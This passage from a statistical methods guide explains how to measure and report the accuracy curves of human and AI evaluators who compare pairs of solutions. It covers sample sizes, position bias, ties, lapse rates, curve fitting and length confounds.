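Adaptive procedures need fewer trials than fixed levels, but they can give different estimates. In *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022) had people judge size, orientation and timing with all three procedures. Fixed levels took 180 to 184 trials, staircases averaged 76 to 115 depending on the task, and QUEST+ stopped at 64. In the size and orientation tasks, the just-noticeable differences from QUEST+ were 22% and 28% smaller than those from fixed levels. We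 can't tell which procedure was right because the people's true sensitivity was unknown. Paire and colleagues also note that adaptive data have sometimes given slopes that are too steep, which earlier work attributes to each trial depending on previous answers.

A compromise is to use an adaptive procedure but vary the stimuli it proposes. *Temporal representation impairment in developmental dyslexia for unisensory and multisensory stimuli*, a study of children's perception of time, used QUEST, the forerunner of QUEST+, and added a random number to each proposed stimulus so that the trials covered the whole curve. About 20% of the trials were easy, to encourage the children.

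For AI evaluators, fixed levels are usually the better choice. Verdicts take little time or money, the experimenter can collect them all at once, and every evaluator judges the same pairs, which makes comparisons between evaluators fairer. Adaptive procedures make more sense when each verdict takes an expert several minutes. Even then, the experimenter can't adjust the gap between two existing routes, and has to choose the unused pair whose gap is closest to the target.

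### How many pairs to use

If an evaluator's true accuracy at some gap is *p* and the test contains *n* independent pairs at that gap, the 95% interval around the measured accuracy is approximately

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 75% accuracy, 100 pairs give an interval of ±8.5 percentage points and 400 pairs give ±4.2. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs. Two equally good evaluators, each tested on its own 100 pairs, could easily differ by 10 points by chance.

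The threshold can be less certain than you might expect from these figures. If all 100 pairs had a gap of 5.4 points, the steep evaluator's estimated threshold would be 5.4 ± 2.1 points. If they all had a gap of 12.6 points instead, the uncertainty would fall to ±1.4 points, but only if the assumed curve is correct and there are no lapses. A fitted curve combines the evidence from all gaps, so it doesn't require 400 pairs in every band.

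The sample size in the formula is the number of independent pairs, not the number of verdicts. If an evaluator judges the same 40 pairs ten times and always repeats its verdicts, the 400 verdicts give no more information than the first 40, so the interval is ±13 points, not ±4.2. Likewise, 200 pairs shown in both orders do not count as 400 pairs.

Pairs from the same problem also overlap. Six routes to the same stops form 15 pairs, but once the gaps between one route and the other five are known, all the other gaps follow. Misreading one route can spoil five verdicts at once, and an awkward map can spoil all 15. A common approximation for the effective number of pairs is

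*n*_effective = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of pairs per problem and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on pairs from the same problem. The facility location solutions that Tso and colleagues collected would give at least 210 pairs from 20 problems, or about 10.5 per problem. With a correlation of 0.2, those 210 pairs would be worth only about 72 independent ones, and the interval at 75% accuracy would be ±10 points instead of ±5.9. Adding problems therefore helps more than adding pairs to the problems already in the test.

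### Presentation order

Many evaluators favour whichever solution they see first, or whichever they see second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three small AI models 1,120 pairs of answers to judge, with each pair shown in both orders. Reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

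Some human annotators also show position bias. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) tested paid online annotators for it and flagged only six of the 346 who compared the reading difficulty of texts. In another set of comparisons, one annotator chose the left-hand item all 96 times.

Order bias can distort the accuracy curve. Suppose the steep evaluator favors whichever route appears first, as if it were 4 points better. It would then choose the first of two identical routes Φ(4/8), or 69%, of the time. At a gap of 5 points, it would be right 87% of the time when the better route came first and 55% when it came second. Always showing the better route first would therefore greatly overstate its accuracy. Showing each pair in both orders would give an average of 71%, a little below the 73% it would score without the bias.

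Even after averaging the two orders, a preference for the first position makes the combined curve flatter. The curve reaches 75% at a quality gap of 6.1 points instead of 5.4, so the bias looks like extra comparison noise. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, object to combining the two orders for this kind of reason and recommend fitting them separately.

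When an evaluator chooses a different solution after the order is swapped, the experimenter has to decide how to score the pair. The next table compares three options for the biased steep evaluator, assuming its random errors in the two showings are independent.

| Quality gap (points) | Pairs that flip | Accuracy without order bias | Flip counts as half right | Flips excluded | Flip counts as wrong |
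|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 55% | 54% | 60% | 26% |
| 5 | 46% | 73% | 71% | 89% | 48% |
| 13 | 14% | 95% | 93% | 99.7% | 86% |

Counting a flip as half right gives the same accuracy as scoring each order separately, and it stays closest to the unbiased curve. Excluding flips makes the evaluator look much more accurate, because most of the excluded pairs are hard. That curve is appropriate only if users will also ask in both orders and discard inconsistent verdicts, and it should be reported with the share of pairs discarded. Counting flips as wrong lowers the score for pure guessing to 25%, so the curve no longer starts at 50%.

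If the evaluator reports a probability for each choice, it is also possible to correct the bias directly. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) adjusts the probability *p* that the first text is better to

α*p* / (α*p* + 1 − *p*)

and sets α so that both positions win equally often overall. In the Bradley-Terry model this shifts every perceived gap by the same amount, so it removes a constant bias but not one that changes from pair to pair. Corrections for order seem to matter most for inconsistent judges. *LCES* (2025) found that its own correction raised Mistral-7B's agreement score on one set of essays from 0.510 to 0.536, while GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658.

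According to the table, flips should also become rarer as the gap grows. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern for 15 AI judges, all now old, on two collections of questions. On one of them, MTBench, individual judges stayed consistent on 57% to 82% of pairs. The length of the texts had little effect on consistency. Most judges also gave stable answers when asked the same question again in the same order, so random variation alone does not explain their position bias.

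Shi and colleagues calculated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, not from an independent measure of quality. They took the distance between a model's win rate and 0.5, counting each flip as half a win, so flips pull the measured gap towards zero. If a judge is consistent on a share *c* of pairs, the win rate is at most 0.5 + *c*/2, so the gap is at most *c*/2. A gap of 0.4 therefore requires a judge to be consistent on at least 80% of pairs. Part of the reported relationship between gap and consistency results from how the gap was calculated.

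*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) avoided this problem by using the difference between two academic papers' human review scores as the gap. AI verdicts were still more consistent when the gap was larger, but the effect was weak. The study deliberately chose papers that differed substantially in quality, which may have hidden a stronger effect among near-ties. An independently measured gap makes it easy to report the flip rate for each band, much as Brocai and Becker did by quartile.

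### Ties

Forced choice prevents evaluators from avoiding hard pairs, but it also makes them guess when they see no difference. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that these guesses can be biased. One person may press "first" when unsure and another "second", and analysts cannot separate these habits from perception using forced-choice data. They recommend adding a third response, "undecided". In their model, the observer gives this response when the perceived difference falls between two boundaries, and the threshold is estimated from the fitted model instead of the raw share of correct answers. In their simulations, this format gave more accurate estimates than forced choice.

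*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that, if guesses are fair, forcing people to guess on ties gives the same expected result as recording ties and counting each one as half a win for both sides. It also shows that fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to such data makes quality differences look smaller than they are. If people would call a third of equal pairs ties, for example, the paper's formula implies that the model understates small differences by 11%.

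But counting ties as half can understate an evaluator's skill, because people who feel they are guessing may still be right more often than chance, as Peirce was. If ties matter, the experimenter can let the evaluator declare one and then ask which solution it would choose if it had to. The forced answers give the discrimination curve, and the declared ties show how cautious the evaluator is. Showing each pair in both orders stops a habit of guessing "first" from favouring the better or the worse solution overall.

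### Repeated verdicts

An AI evaluator can also contradict itself when the question stays the same, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this with two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 tasks, each model compared the same two answers 50 times. The answers were deliberately close in quality. When the judges scored them separately, the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

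On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the majority for the same pair, but a minority of tasks accounted for most of the disagreement. The median across tasks was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each model. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

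Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 trials to see how often a sample's majority verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. On average, reaching 90% took 3 trials and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

These figures measure how stable the verdicts are, not whether they are correct. The study had no independent measure of which answer was better, so the 50-trial majority may be wrong. An evaluator that always chose the longer answer would match its own majority on every first trial, even when the longer answer was worse. When the 50 trials split almost evenly, which answer gets the majority is partly due to chance.

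Repetition can only remove the part of an evaluator's error that changes from one trial to the next. Suppose half of the steep evaluator's squared noise of 64 is random variation between trials and the other half is a fixed error on each pair. Averaging its perceived gap over many trials would reduce its noise from 8 points to √32, or 5.7, and its threshold from 5.4 to 3.8, but no further. A majority vote is in effect a different evaluator from a single verdict, and a curve should use whichever one people will rely on in practice. With a fixed budget, new pairs usually improve the curve more than repeating old ones.

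### Human evaluators

An AI model can judge each pair in a fresh session, but a person who sees the same two routes in the opposite order five minutes later may remember the earlier choice and repeat it. The experimenter can put many other pairs or a day between the two showings, or show each order to different people.

People's accuracy also changes during a session. Paire and colleagues gave their participants 64 practice trials, yet in the orientation task the just-noticeable difference still fell over the following hour as people improved. Fatigue and boredom can have the opposite effect. Each block of trials should contain the full range of gaps, because if all the small gaps came at the end of the session, tiredness would look like low sensitivity to small gaps. At 30 seconds a verdict, one person can judge only 120 pairs in an hour, which is barely enough to measure accuracy at a single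 gap to within 8 points.

A time limit is part of the task being measured. Someone who has ten seconds to compare two routes will probably have more comparison noise than someone who has ten minutes, and their curves measure accuracy on different tasks. The limit should match the time evaluators will have in real use.

Expertise matters for a similar reason. Combining experts and novices can produce a curve that describes neither group. If half of the evaluators are experts with a noise of 4 points and half are novices with a noise of 16, then at a gap of 20 points the experts are almost always right and the novices are right 89% of the time. Their combined accuracy is about 95%, which looks like a 5% lapse rate even though nobody has lapsed. The experimenter should fit a separate curve to each group, or to each person if there are enough verdicts.

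Evaluators should not know who or what produced each solution. A dispatcher who knows that one route came from a senior planner and the other from a new program may judge by reputation instead of by the routes themselves. Even without names, map colours, file formats or a familiar way of numbering the stops can reveal the source. Redrawing every route in the same format removes these clues without changing the routes.

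## Fitting the curve and reporting it

After the test, the experimenter has a list of choices, each with a known quality gap. The simplest formula for the curve, Φ(Δ/σ), does not account for an evaluator favouring whichever solution comes first or sometimes erring on obvious pairs. The full model adds a parameter for each of these effects.

### The full model

Call the two solutions A and B, and let *d* be the quality of A minus the quality of B. This signed gap is positive when A is better and negative when B is better. For the van, *d* is 10 when route B is 10 percentage points longer than route A. The probability that the evaluator chooses A is

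P(choose A) = λ + (1 − 2λ) Φ((*d* − *b*) / σ)

The comparison noise, σ, determines how gradually the choices change from B to A as *d* rises. The bias, *b*, is the signed gap at which the evaluator is equally likely to choose either solution. It has the same unit as quality, so *b* = −5 means that the evaluator treats A as if it were 5 points better than it is. The lapse rate, λ, is the error rate that remains at the largest gaps. The table shows how the probability of choosing A changes as each parameter is varied separately.

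| Signed gap (points) | σ = 10, *b* = 0, λ = 0.04 | σ = 20 | *b* = −5 | λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 4% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| −20 | 6% | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| −5 | 32% | 41% | 50% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 59% | 81% | 65% |
| 20 | 94% | 81% | 95% | 88% |
| 40 | 96% | 94% | 96% | 90% |

More noise makes the curve shallower, bias moves it sideways, and lapses squeeze it from above and below.

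The meaning of *b* depends on which solution is labelled A. It measures order bias if A is always the solution shown first, and the evaluator's bias towards a particular planner if A is always that planner's route. Assigning the labels at random would push *b* towards zero and turn the bias into noise.

The term "lapse rate" also has two meanings. *Psychophysical measurements in children* uses it for the share of trials on which the observer isn't attending. Half of the guesses on those trials are right by luck, so a lapse rate of 5% lowers the top of the curve only to 97.5%. In the formula above, λ is the error rate at the top of the curve. A λ of 0.04 puts the top at 96%, which an evaluator would reach if it guessed on 8% of pairs.

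The value of λ also doesn't show why the errors happen. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* traces some of them to earlier trials rather than to inattention. An AI evaluator that judges each pair in a fresh session can't be influenced by earlier trials, but it may misread the instructions or garble its answer.

The formula uses the same λ at both ends of the curve. If an evaluator answers "first" whenever it is confused, its errors will occur mostly on pairs where the second solution is better, and the two ends need separate lapse rates. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* fits the curve with separate lapse rates and keeps the lapse parameters only when they improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

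### From signed gaps to accuracy

A discrimination curve shows accuracy against the unsigned gap, Δ. With no bias, the signed formula converts easily. If A is better, then *d* = Δ and the right answer is A, so

P(correct) = λ + (1 − 2λ) Φ(Δ / σ)

If B is better, then *d* = −Δ, and the evaluator correctly picks B with probability 1 − λ − (1 − 2λ) Φ(−Δ/σ). Since Φ(−*z*) = 1 − Φ(*z*), this simplifies to the same expression as when A is better. As Δ grows, accuracy approaches 1 − λ.

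If a dispatcher judges routes with a noise of 10 points, a lapse rate of 0.04 and no bias, their accuracy at each gap is 0.04 + 0.92 × Φ(gap / 10).

| Gap (points) | Δ / σ | Φ(Δ / σ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.579 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.691 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 81% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.977 | 94% |
| 40 | 4.0 | over 0.999 | 96% |

The threshold is the gap Δ at which accuracy reaches 0.75. At that accuracy, Φ(Δ/σ) = (0.75 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 0.772. The cumulative normal curve reaches 0.772 at Δ/σ = 0.745, so with σ = 10 the threshold is about 7.4 points.

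Other authors define the threshold differently, so the same dispatcher would get a different value. Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill, whose two 2001 papers are standard references on fitting these curves, leave lapses out of the definition, which would give a threshold of 6.7 points. *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism* fits the signed model above but calls σ the threshold, which would give 10 points.

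### Finding the parameters

In practice the experimenter knows the verdicts and has to estimate the parameters from them. Suppose the dispatcher judges one pair at each of the five gaps for each of 200 delivery problems. The 1,000 pairs take just over eight hours at 30 seconds each. The dispatcher is right on 115 of the 200 pairs at a gap of 2 points, 135 at 5 points, 163 at 10, 188 at 20 and 192 at 40.

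Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the parameters that make these verdicts most probable. For example, for the pairs with a gap of 10 and with λ kept at 0.04, a noise of 10 points gives each right answer a probability of 81% and each wrong one 19%. With a noise of 20 points, the probabilities are 68% and 32%. Multiplying these probabilities across all 163 right and 37 wrong answers shows that the observed results are more than 16,000 times as probable with the lower noise.

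A computer does this for all the verdicts at once. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product of 1,000 probabilities is inconveniently small:

log-likelihood = Σ [*y* ln P + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − P)]

Here *y* is 1 if the evaluator chose A and 0 if it chose B, P is the model's probability of choosing A for that pair, and the sum runs over all verdicts. The program adjusts σ, *b* and λ until the sum stops rising. For the dispatcher's results, the best fit has a noise of about 10 points and a lapse rate of about 4%.

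### Why the lapse rate should not be fixed at zero

Experimenters often simplify the fit by setting λ to zero. For the dispatcher, this would raise the estimated noise from 10 points to about 16 and the threshold from 7.4 points to about 11. The fitted accuracy at a gap of 10 points would be 73%, although the dispatcher was right on 81.5% of those pairs.

The dispatcher's eight errors at a gap of 40 distort the fit. Without lapses, an evaluator with a noise of 10 points would make such an error once in about 32,000 pairs, and one with a noise of 20 points would make it once in 44. The fit can only account for the errors by raising the noise estimate, even though this makes it worse at the smaller gaps.

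Wichmann and Hill showed in *The psychometric function I* (2001) that a single mistake can distort the fitted slope when λ is fixed at zero. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of trials on a visual task, but blinks on the last and easiest trial and guesses wrong. That one answer cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, whereas the slope hardly changes if λ is free to vary. In their simulations of observers who lapsed on up to 5% of trials, fixing λ at zero made slopes up to 30% too shallow. Collecting more data narrowed the intervals but didn't reduce the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

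Wichmann and Hill recommend letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06, and they found the resulting estimates essentially unbiased in all but small samples. In *The psychometric function* (Prins, 2012), Nicolaas Prins confirmed that assuming no lapses causes bias, but he still found a significant bias in his simulations when he let λ vary as Wichmann and Hill recommend.

λ is hard to estimate unless the test includes very easy pairs. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide from the makers of the Palamedes Toolbox fitting program, simulates 3,000 trials from an observer who never lapses, all at levels where accuracy was between about 62% and 85%. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6% and 10% were virtually identical over that range, so the data could not separate them. The data still determined the point of 75% accuracy well, but not the noise or the lapse rate. Trials from adaptive procedures can cause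 similar trouble, and Kuss et al. (2005) advise against using them to estimate a whole curve when the procedure was designed to find a single point.

The remedy is to include the very easy pairs recommended earlier. These pairs also do the most harm when λ is fixed at zero.

The upper limit of 0.06 on λ was meant for trained observers of simple stimuli. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* raises it to 0.1 to allow for inattention in elderly people and neurological patients. An AI evaluator may lapse more often than either group, so if the fitted λ equals the limit, the limit is probably too low.

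### Intervals from whole problems

An estimated threshold needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. This method fits the curve to many artificial data sets and measures how much the estimates vary. In *The psychometric function II*, Wichmann and Hill recommend generating these data sets by simulating new answers from the fitted curve. Resampling the real answers instead treats each observed proportion as if it were exactly right.

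Both versions treat the verdicts as independent, but those on the same problem overlap, so the experimenter should resample whole problems:

1. Draw 200 problems at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every verdict that belongs to each drawn problem, including repeats and reversed orders.
3. Fit the curve and record the threshold and the other parameters.
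4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the values.

In the earlier example, where 210 pairs carried only as much information as 72 independent ones, resampling single pairs would have made the interval about 40% too narrow. With only 20 problems, even resampling whole problems gives rough intervals.

Some resampled curves may never reach 75%. The experimenter should count the thresholds of these curves as above the tested range, because discarding them would make the upper limit look lower than it is.

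The experimenter's choice of what to resample depends on what the result is meant to cover. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) fitted a curve for each person and each photograph, then resampled the people to get an average threshold for each photograph. Their intervals account for variation among viewers but not among photographs. To support a claim about dispatchers in general, the experimenter has to resample dispatchers as well as problems.

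### Several evaluators or many problems

With a single evaluator and a large set of problems, one curve is usually enough, with intervals computed by resampling whole problems. The curve describes the evaluator's average accuracy on problems of that kind. Fitting separate curves for several evaluators requires enough verdicts from each. Wichmann and Hill found that 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates under some ways of placing the stimuli.

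If ten dispatchers have each judged 60 pairs, separate curves will be erratic, and a single pooled curve will hide the differences between them. This is where a multilevel model helps. It gives each dispatcher *j* a noise σⱼ but assumes that these values come from a common distribution:

ln σⱼ = μ + *u*ⱼ, where *u*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here μ describes the typical dispatcher and τ describes how much dispatchers differ. The fit estimates μ, τ and the individual values together, and it pulls the estimates for dispatchers with few or erratic verdicts closer to the group's. The biases and lapse rates can also have their own distributions. Palamedes Toolbox recommends this approach especially for lapse rates, because one person rarely lapses often enough to estimate their rate from their verdicts alone.

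If some maps are harder to read than others, the fit can include a term of the same kind for problems. This term is worth adding when the experimenter wants to know how much the noise differs between problems, or when some problems contribute many more pairs than others.

A typical evaluator's curve differs from the average of the evaluators' curves. In the earlier mix of experts and novices, with noises of 4 and 16 points, the typical noise on a logarithmic scale is 8 points. An evaluator with that noise would be right 99.4% of the time at a gap of 20, while the group's average is 95%. A report should state which curve it gives. The average is the better guide if the next verdict could come from anyone in the group.

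### Bins, fitted formulas and monotone curves

The simplest curve plots the share of right answers in each gap range. Plotting it requires no assumption about its shape, so every report should include it. But each point uses only the pairs in its range, and the result depends on where the experimenter draws the boundaries. For example, a range from 0 to 10 points mixes pairs on which the evaluator is nearly guessing with fairly easy ones.

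A fitted formula also covers the gaps between the points, but it imposes a shape. Under the full model with no bias, accuracy rises fastest at a gap of zero and more slowly from there. An evaluator who ignores differences below 5 points and notices larger ones would have a different curve, flat at first and then steep. The Weibull function that Wichmann and Hill use can take either form:

P(correct) = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ)(1 − e^(−(Δ/α)^β))

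Here α sets the scale of the gaps. When β is above 1, the curve starts out flat.

Choosing the wrong formula affects the threshold estimate less than the rest of the fitted curve. In *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2005), simulations in which the fitted formula differed from the true one gave wrong estimates of every parameter except the threshold.

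A monotone fit assumes only that accuracy never falls as the gap grows. For example, if five ranges with equal numbers of pairs have accuracies of 58%, 71%, 67%, 86% and 94%, accuracy falls between the second and third ranges, so the method merges them and gives both 69%. The result is a staircase, which is less convenient than a smooth curve for reading off a threshold. The method also removes dips, even real ones, so the plot should still show the unmerged accuracies.

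For most tests, the best figure shows the binned accuracies with their intervals and a fitted curve. A monotone fit is useful when the formula clearly misses the points but accuracy still rises overall.

### Checking the fit

A look at the plot will catch the worst failures. A formal check starts from the deviance, which measures how far the observed accuracies lie from the fitted ones:

*D* = 2 Σ *nᵢ* [*yᵢ* ln(*yᵢ*/*pᵢ*) + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln((1 − *yᵢ*)/(1 − *pᵢ*))]

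For gap range *i*, *nᵢ* is the number of pairs, *yᵢ* is the observed accuracy, and *pᵢ* is the accuracy on the fitted curve. A perfect match between observed and fitted accuracy gives zero.

Textbooks compare the deviance, *D*, with a chi-squared distribution, but this can be very inaccurate when each gap has few verdicts. In a simulation by Wichmann and Hill with two trials at each of 60 levels, the textbook test rejected 31% of the data sets that it should have accepted, and with 240 levels it rejected 90%. Evaluator tests are prone to this problem because nearly every natural pair has its own gap. The experimenter should group the pairs into ranges, simulate about 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve, and check whether the real data's deviance is unusually large compared with theirs.

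A large deviance can occur even when the formula is right, because the evaluator improved or tired during the test or because verdicts on the same problem are correlated. A very small deviance is also suspicious. The dispatcher's results have a deviance of about 0.01, whereas simulated tests with five gaps would average about 5. I chose the dispatcher's numbers to match the curve, but real data that fit so closely would suggest that someone had removed the points that didn't fit.

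The overall deviance can also miss a pattern in the errors of the fit. Wichmann and Hill describe a set of visual data whose deviance was near the middle of the simulated values, but the observer did better than the curve where predicted accuracy was low and worse where it was high. Only 0.15% of the simulated data sets had such a strongly negative correlation between the errors and predicted accuracy, so Wichmann and Hill rejected the formula. Plotting the errors against time can reveal learning, and plotting them against the average quality of each pair can reveal that good routes are harder to compare than poor ones.

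### Curves without a threshold

If accuracy stays close to 50% at every gap, a fitted curve can't show why, because very high noise and a lapse rate near one half produce the same flat line. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* sensibly attempts no fit when a listener's results don't differ significantly from chance. Such a listener should still appear in the results. In *Velocity-Based LOD Reduction in Virtual Reality*, Petrescu, Warren and colleagues (2023) had 17 people compare the quality of 3D models and excluded two whose answers were too noisy to fit. If those two were the least able to see the differences, the average threshold of the other 15 makes the group look more sensitive than it was.

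If the curve is flat but well above 50%, the evaluator is probably responding to something that goes along with quality but doesn't grow with the gap, such as a tidy layout.

A dip in the middle of the curve may be chance, so the experimenter should first check whether a rising curve fits within the intervals. If it doesn't, the pairs in that range may come from a few confusing problems, or the better solutions there may be unusually short or plain. If the dip remains after these checks, as in some published measurements, the experimenter should report the binned accuracies as the result, because the curve may cross 75% three times and picking one crossing would be arbitrary.

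If accuracy never reaches 75% within the tested range, there is no threshold to report, though fitting software may produce one anyway. Suppose an evaluator is right 65% of the time at the largest tested gap, 10 points. With λ at zero, that accuracy implies a noise of 26 points and a threshold of 17.5, but no tested pair had a gap that large. The curve may equally well level off at 65%, in which case accuracy would not reach 75% at any gap. The report can instead give the accuracy at the largest tested gap, or the gap at which accuracy reaches a lower level such as 60%.

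### Comparing two evaluators

Suppose an AI model judges the same 1,000 pairs as the dispatcher. Its noise is only 5 points, but its lapse rate is 12%.

| | Dispatcher | AI model | Difference (AI model − dispatcher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% threshold | 7.4 points | 4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Lapse rate | 4% | 12% | +8 points |
| Accuracy at a gap of 5 | 68% | 76% | +8 points |
| Accuracy at a gap of 20 | 94% | 88% | −6 points |

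The AI model has the better threshold, but the dispatcher makes fewer mistakes when the gap is above about 13 points. A comparison therefore needs to report the differences in threshold, lapse rate, and accuracy at a gap that matters for the job, ideally one chosen before seeing the results.

Using the same pairs makes these differences more precise, because both evaluators tend to make mistakes on a confusing map and part of the error cancels. At a gap of 20 points, the dispatcher is right on 188 of the 200 pairs and the AI model on 176. Their separate 95% intervals, about 91% to 97% and 83% to 93%, overlap. But if only the dispatcher is right on 18 pairs and only the AI model is right on 6, the difference is (18 − 6) / 200, or 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11, which excludes zero.

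To compare thresholds or lapse rates, the experimenter can resample the problems as before, fit both curves to each sample, and record the difference. Petrescu and colleagues made a similar matched comparison. They fitted one curve to each person's data for slow head movements and another for fast ones, then tested the differences within each person. At the 75% threshold, software had removed about 75% of the model's detail in the slow condition and about 82% in the fast one.

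Wichmann and Hill found that the fitted λ is generally a poor estimate of the true lapse rate, so a direct count of errors on pairs with very large quality gaps is easier to defend.

### Different units and domains

A threshold of 7.4 points for routes can't be compared directly with one of 0.5 standard deviations for molecules, because they are on different scales. Giving both in percentages doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of 2 points would be good for the facility location plans that Tso and colleagues collected, which were typically about 9% from the optimum, but almost useless for their production plans, most of which were within 1% of it.

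A threshold is more informative when reported with the range of gaps that evaluators will encounter. If routes have optimality gaps with a standard deviation of 5 points, only 29% of random pairs are further apart than the dispatcher's threshold. If the standard deviation is 10 points, 60% are, so the same dispatcher would find judging routes much easier in the second case. Comparing domains therefore requires the accuracy on typical pairs from each, as well as the two curves.

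Noise parameters from different formulas aren't comparable either, even in the same domain, because the σ of a normal curve, the *s* of a Bradley-Terry curve and the α of a Weibull curve are different quantities. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* repeats a recommendation to use the steepest slope of the curve instead. For the dispatcher, the steepest slope is 3.7 percentage points of accuracy per point of gap.

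Stakes may also affect the curve. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) models people who decide how much effort to spend on telling two options apart. It predicts steeper curves and fewer errors on easy choices when the rewards are larger. If that holds for dispatchers, a curve from an unpaid test would understate how well they judge routes they have to drive.

### What to report

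The table is a checklist, filled in for the dispatcher. The parameter intervals are approximate and assume a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same problem.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of the gap | Percentage points of the shortest possible route |
| Source of the gap | Route lengths from road distances, with the optimum proven by a solver |
| Pairs and problems per gap range | 200 pairs from 200 problems at each of five gaps; the same 200 problems throughout |
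| Accuracy at gaps of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, with 95% intervals | 58% (51–64), 68% (61–74), 82% (76–87), 94% (91–97), 96% (93–99) |
| Formula and fitting method | Normal curve with lapses, maximum likelihood, λ free |
| Comparison noise | 10 points (7.6 to 13) |
| Lapse rate | 4% (1% to 7%) |
| Bias towards the first route | 0 points (−1.6 to 1.6) |
| Threshold | 7.4 points at 75% accuracy, lapses included (5.8 to 9.5) |
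| Rule for ties | No ties allowed |
| Rule for order | Each pair shown once, with the better route first in a random half |

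## Separating quality from length and style

A curve that rises with the quality gap doesn't prove that the evaluator is judging quality. Suppose delivery planners submit written plans, each with a route and an explanation, and better planners tend to write more. An evaluator that ignored the routes and always picked the wordier plan would be right whenever the better plan had more words. If the better plan has more words in 55% of pairs at a gap of 2 points, 65% at 5, 80% at 10 and 95% at 20, the evaluator's accuracy would match those percentages, giving a smooth curve with a threshold of about 8 points.

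Headings, bold type, lists and a confident tone can mislead in the same way. If any feature becomes more common in the better solution as the quality gap grows, the measured accuracy of an evaluator that responds only to that feature will also rise.

### Separate curves for longer and shorter solutions

The simplest diagnostic is to split the pairs by whether the better solution is longer or shorter, then plot accuracy against quality gap for each group. An evaluator that always picks the longer solution scores 100% at every gap when the better solution is longer and 0% when it is shorter. An evaluator that judges only quality has the same curve for both groups.

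Most evaluators probably respond to both quality and length, so the table adds a mixed evaluator that does the same. For simplicity, one plan in each pair is exactly twice as long as the other.

| Gap (points) | Always picks the longer plan, all pairs | Mixed, better plan longer | Mixed, better plan shorter | Mixed, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 63% | 46% | 56% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% | 54% | 64% |
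| 10 | 80% | 79% | 66% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% | 84% | 91% |

The combined curve makes the mixed evaluator look better than it is. The curve passes 75% accuracy before the gap reaches 10 points, but on plans of equal length the evaluator would need a gap of 11. Part of the rise in accuracy occurs because the better plan is more often the longer one as the gap widens.

Natural pairs may contain too few exceptions for this diagnostic. In a test with 200 pairs at a gap of 20 points, the better plan would be the shorter one in only 10. The experimenter should therefore draw equal numbers of pairs where the better plan is shorter and pairs where it is longer in every gap range, if the pool of solutions allows it.

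The signed-gap model is a more compact way to run the same check. If A is always the longer solution, the bias *b* measures how many points of quality the evaluator treats the extra length as worth.

### Matching and rewriting

An experimenter can remove much of the problem before collecting any verdicts by pairing only solutions of similar length. For the mixed evaluator, limiting the length difference to 10% leaves a bias equivalent to at most half a point of quality. But matching discards pairs, and those that remain may be unusual. If good plans are normally long, a good plan that matches a poor one in length is unusually terse, or the poor one is unusually wordy. Matching on length also doesn't control for headings or tone, and matching on more features leaves fewer pairs.

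Rewriting every solution in a common style keeps the pairs. The danger is that whoever does the rewriting, often an AI model, will correct a mistake or drop a necessary step. How to check for this depends on the kind of solution:

- For a plan, read the decisions out of the rewritten text and recompute the cost, which should be identical.
- For a program, run the same tests on both versions and compare running times if speed is part of quality.
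- For an essay or a proof, list the claims and steps in the original, and have someone who doesn't know the evaluator's verdicts confirm that the rewrite contains all of them and nothing new.

Asking raters which version they prefer is a weaker check, because they may prefer longer texts. Finding no clear preference in a small sample also proves little. If 20 comparisons split 10 to 10, the 95% interval for the share preferring the rewrite is about 28% to 72%.

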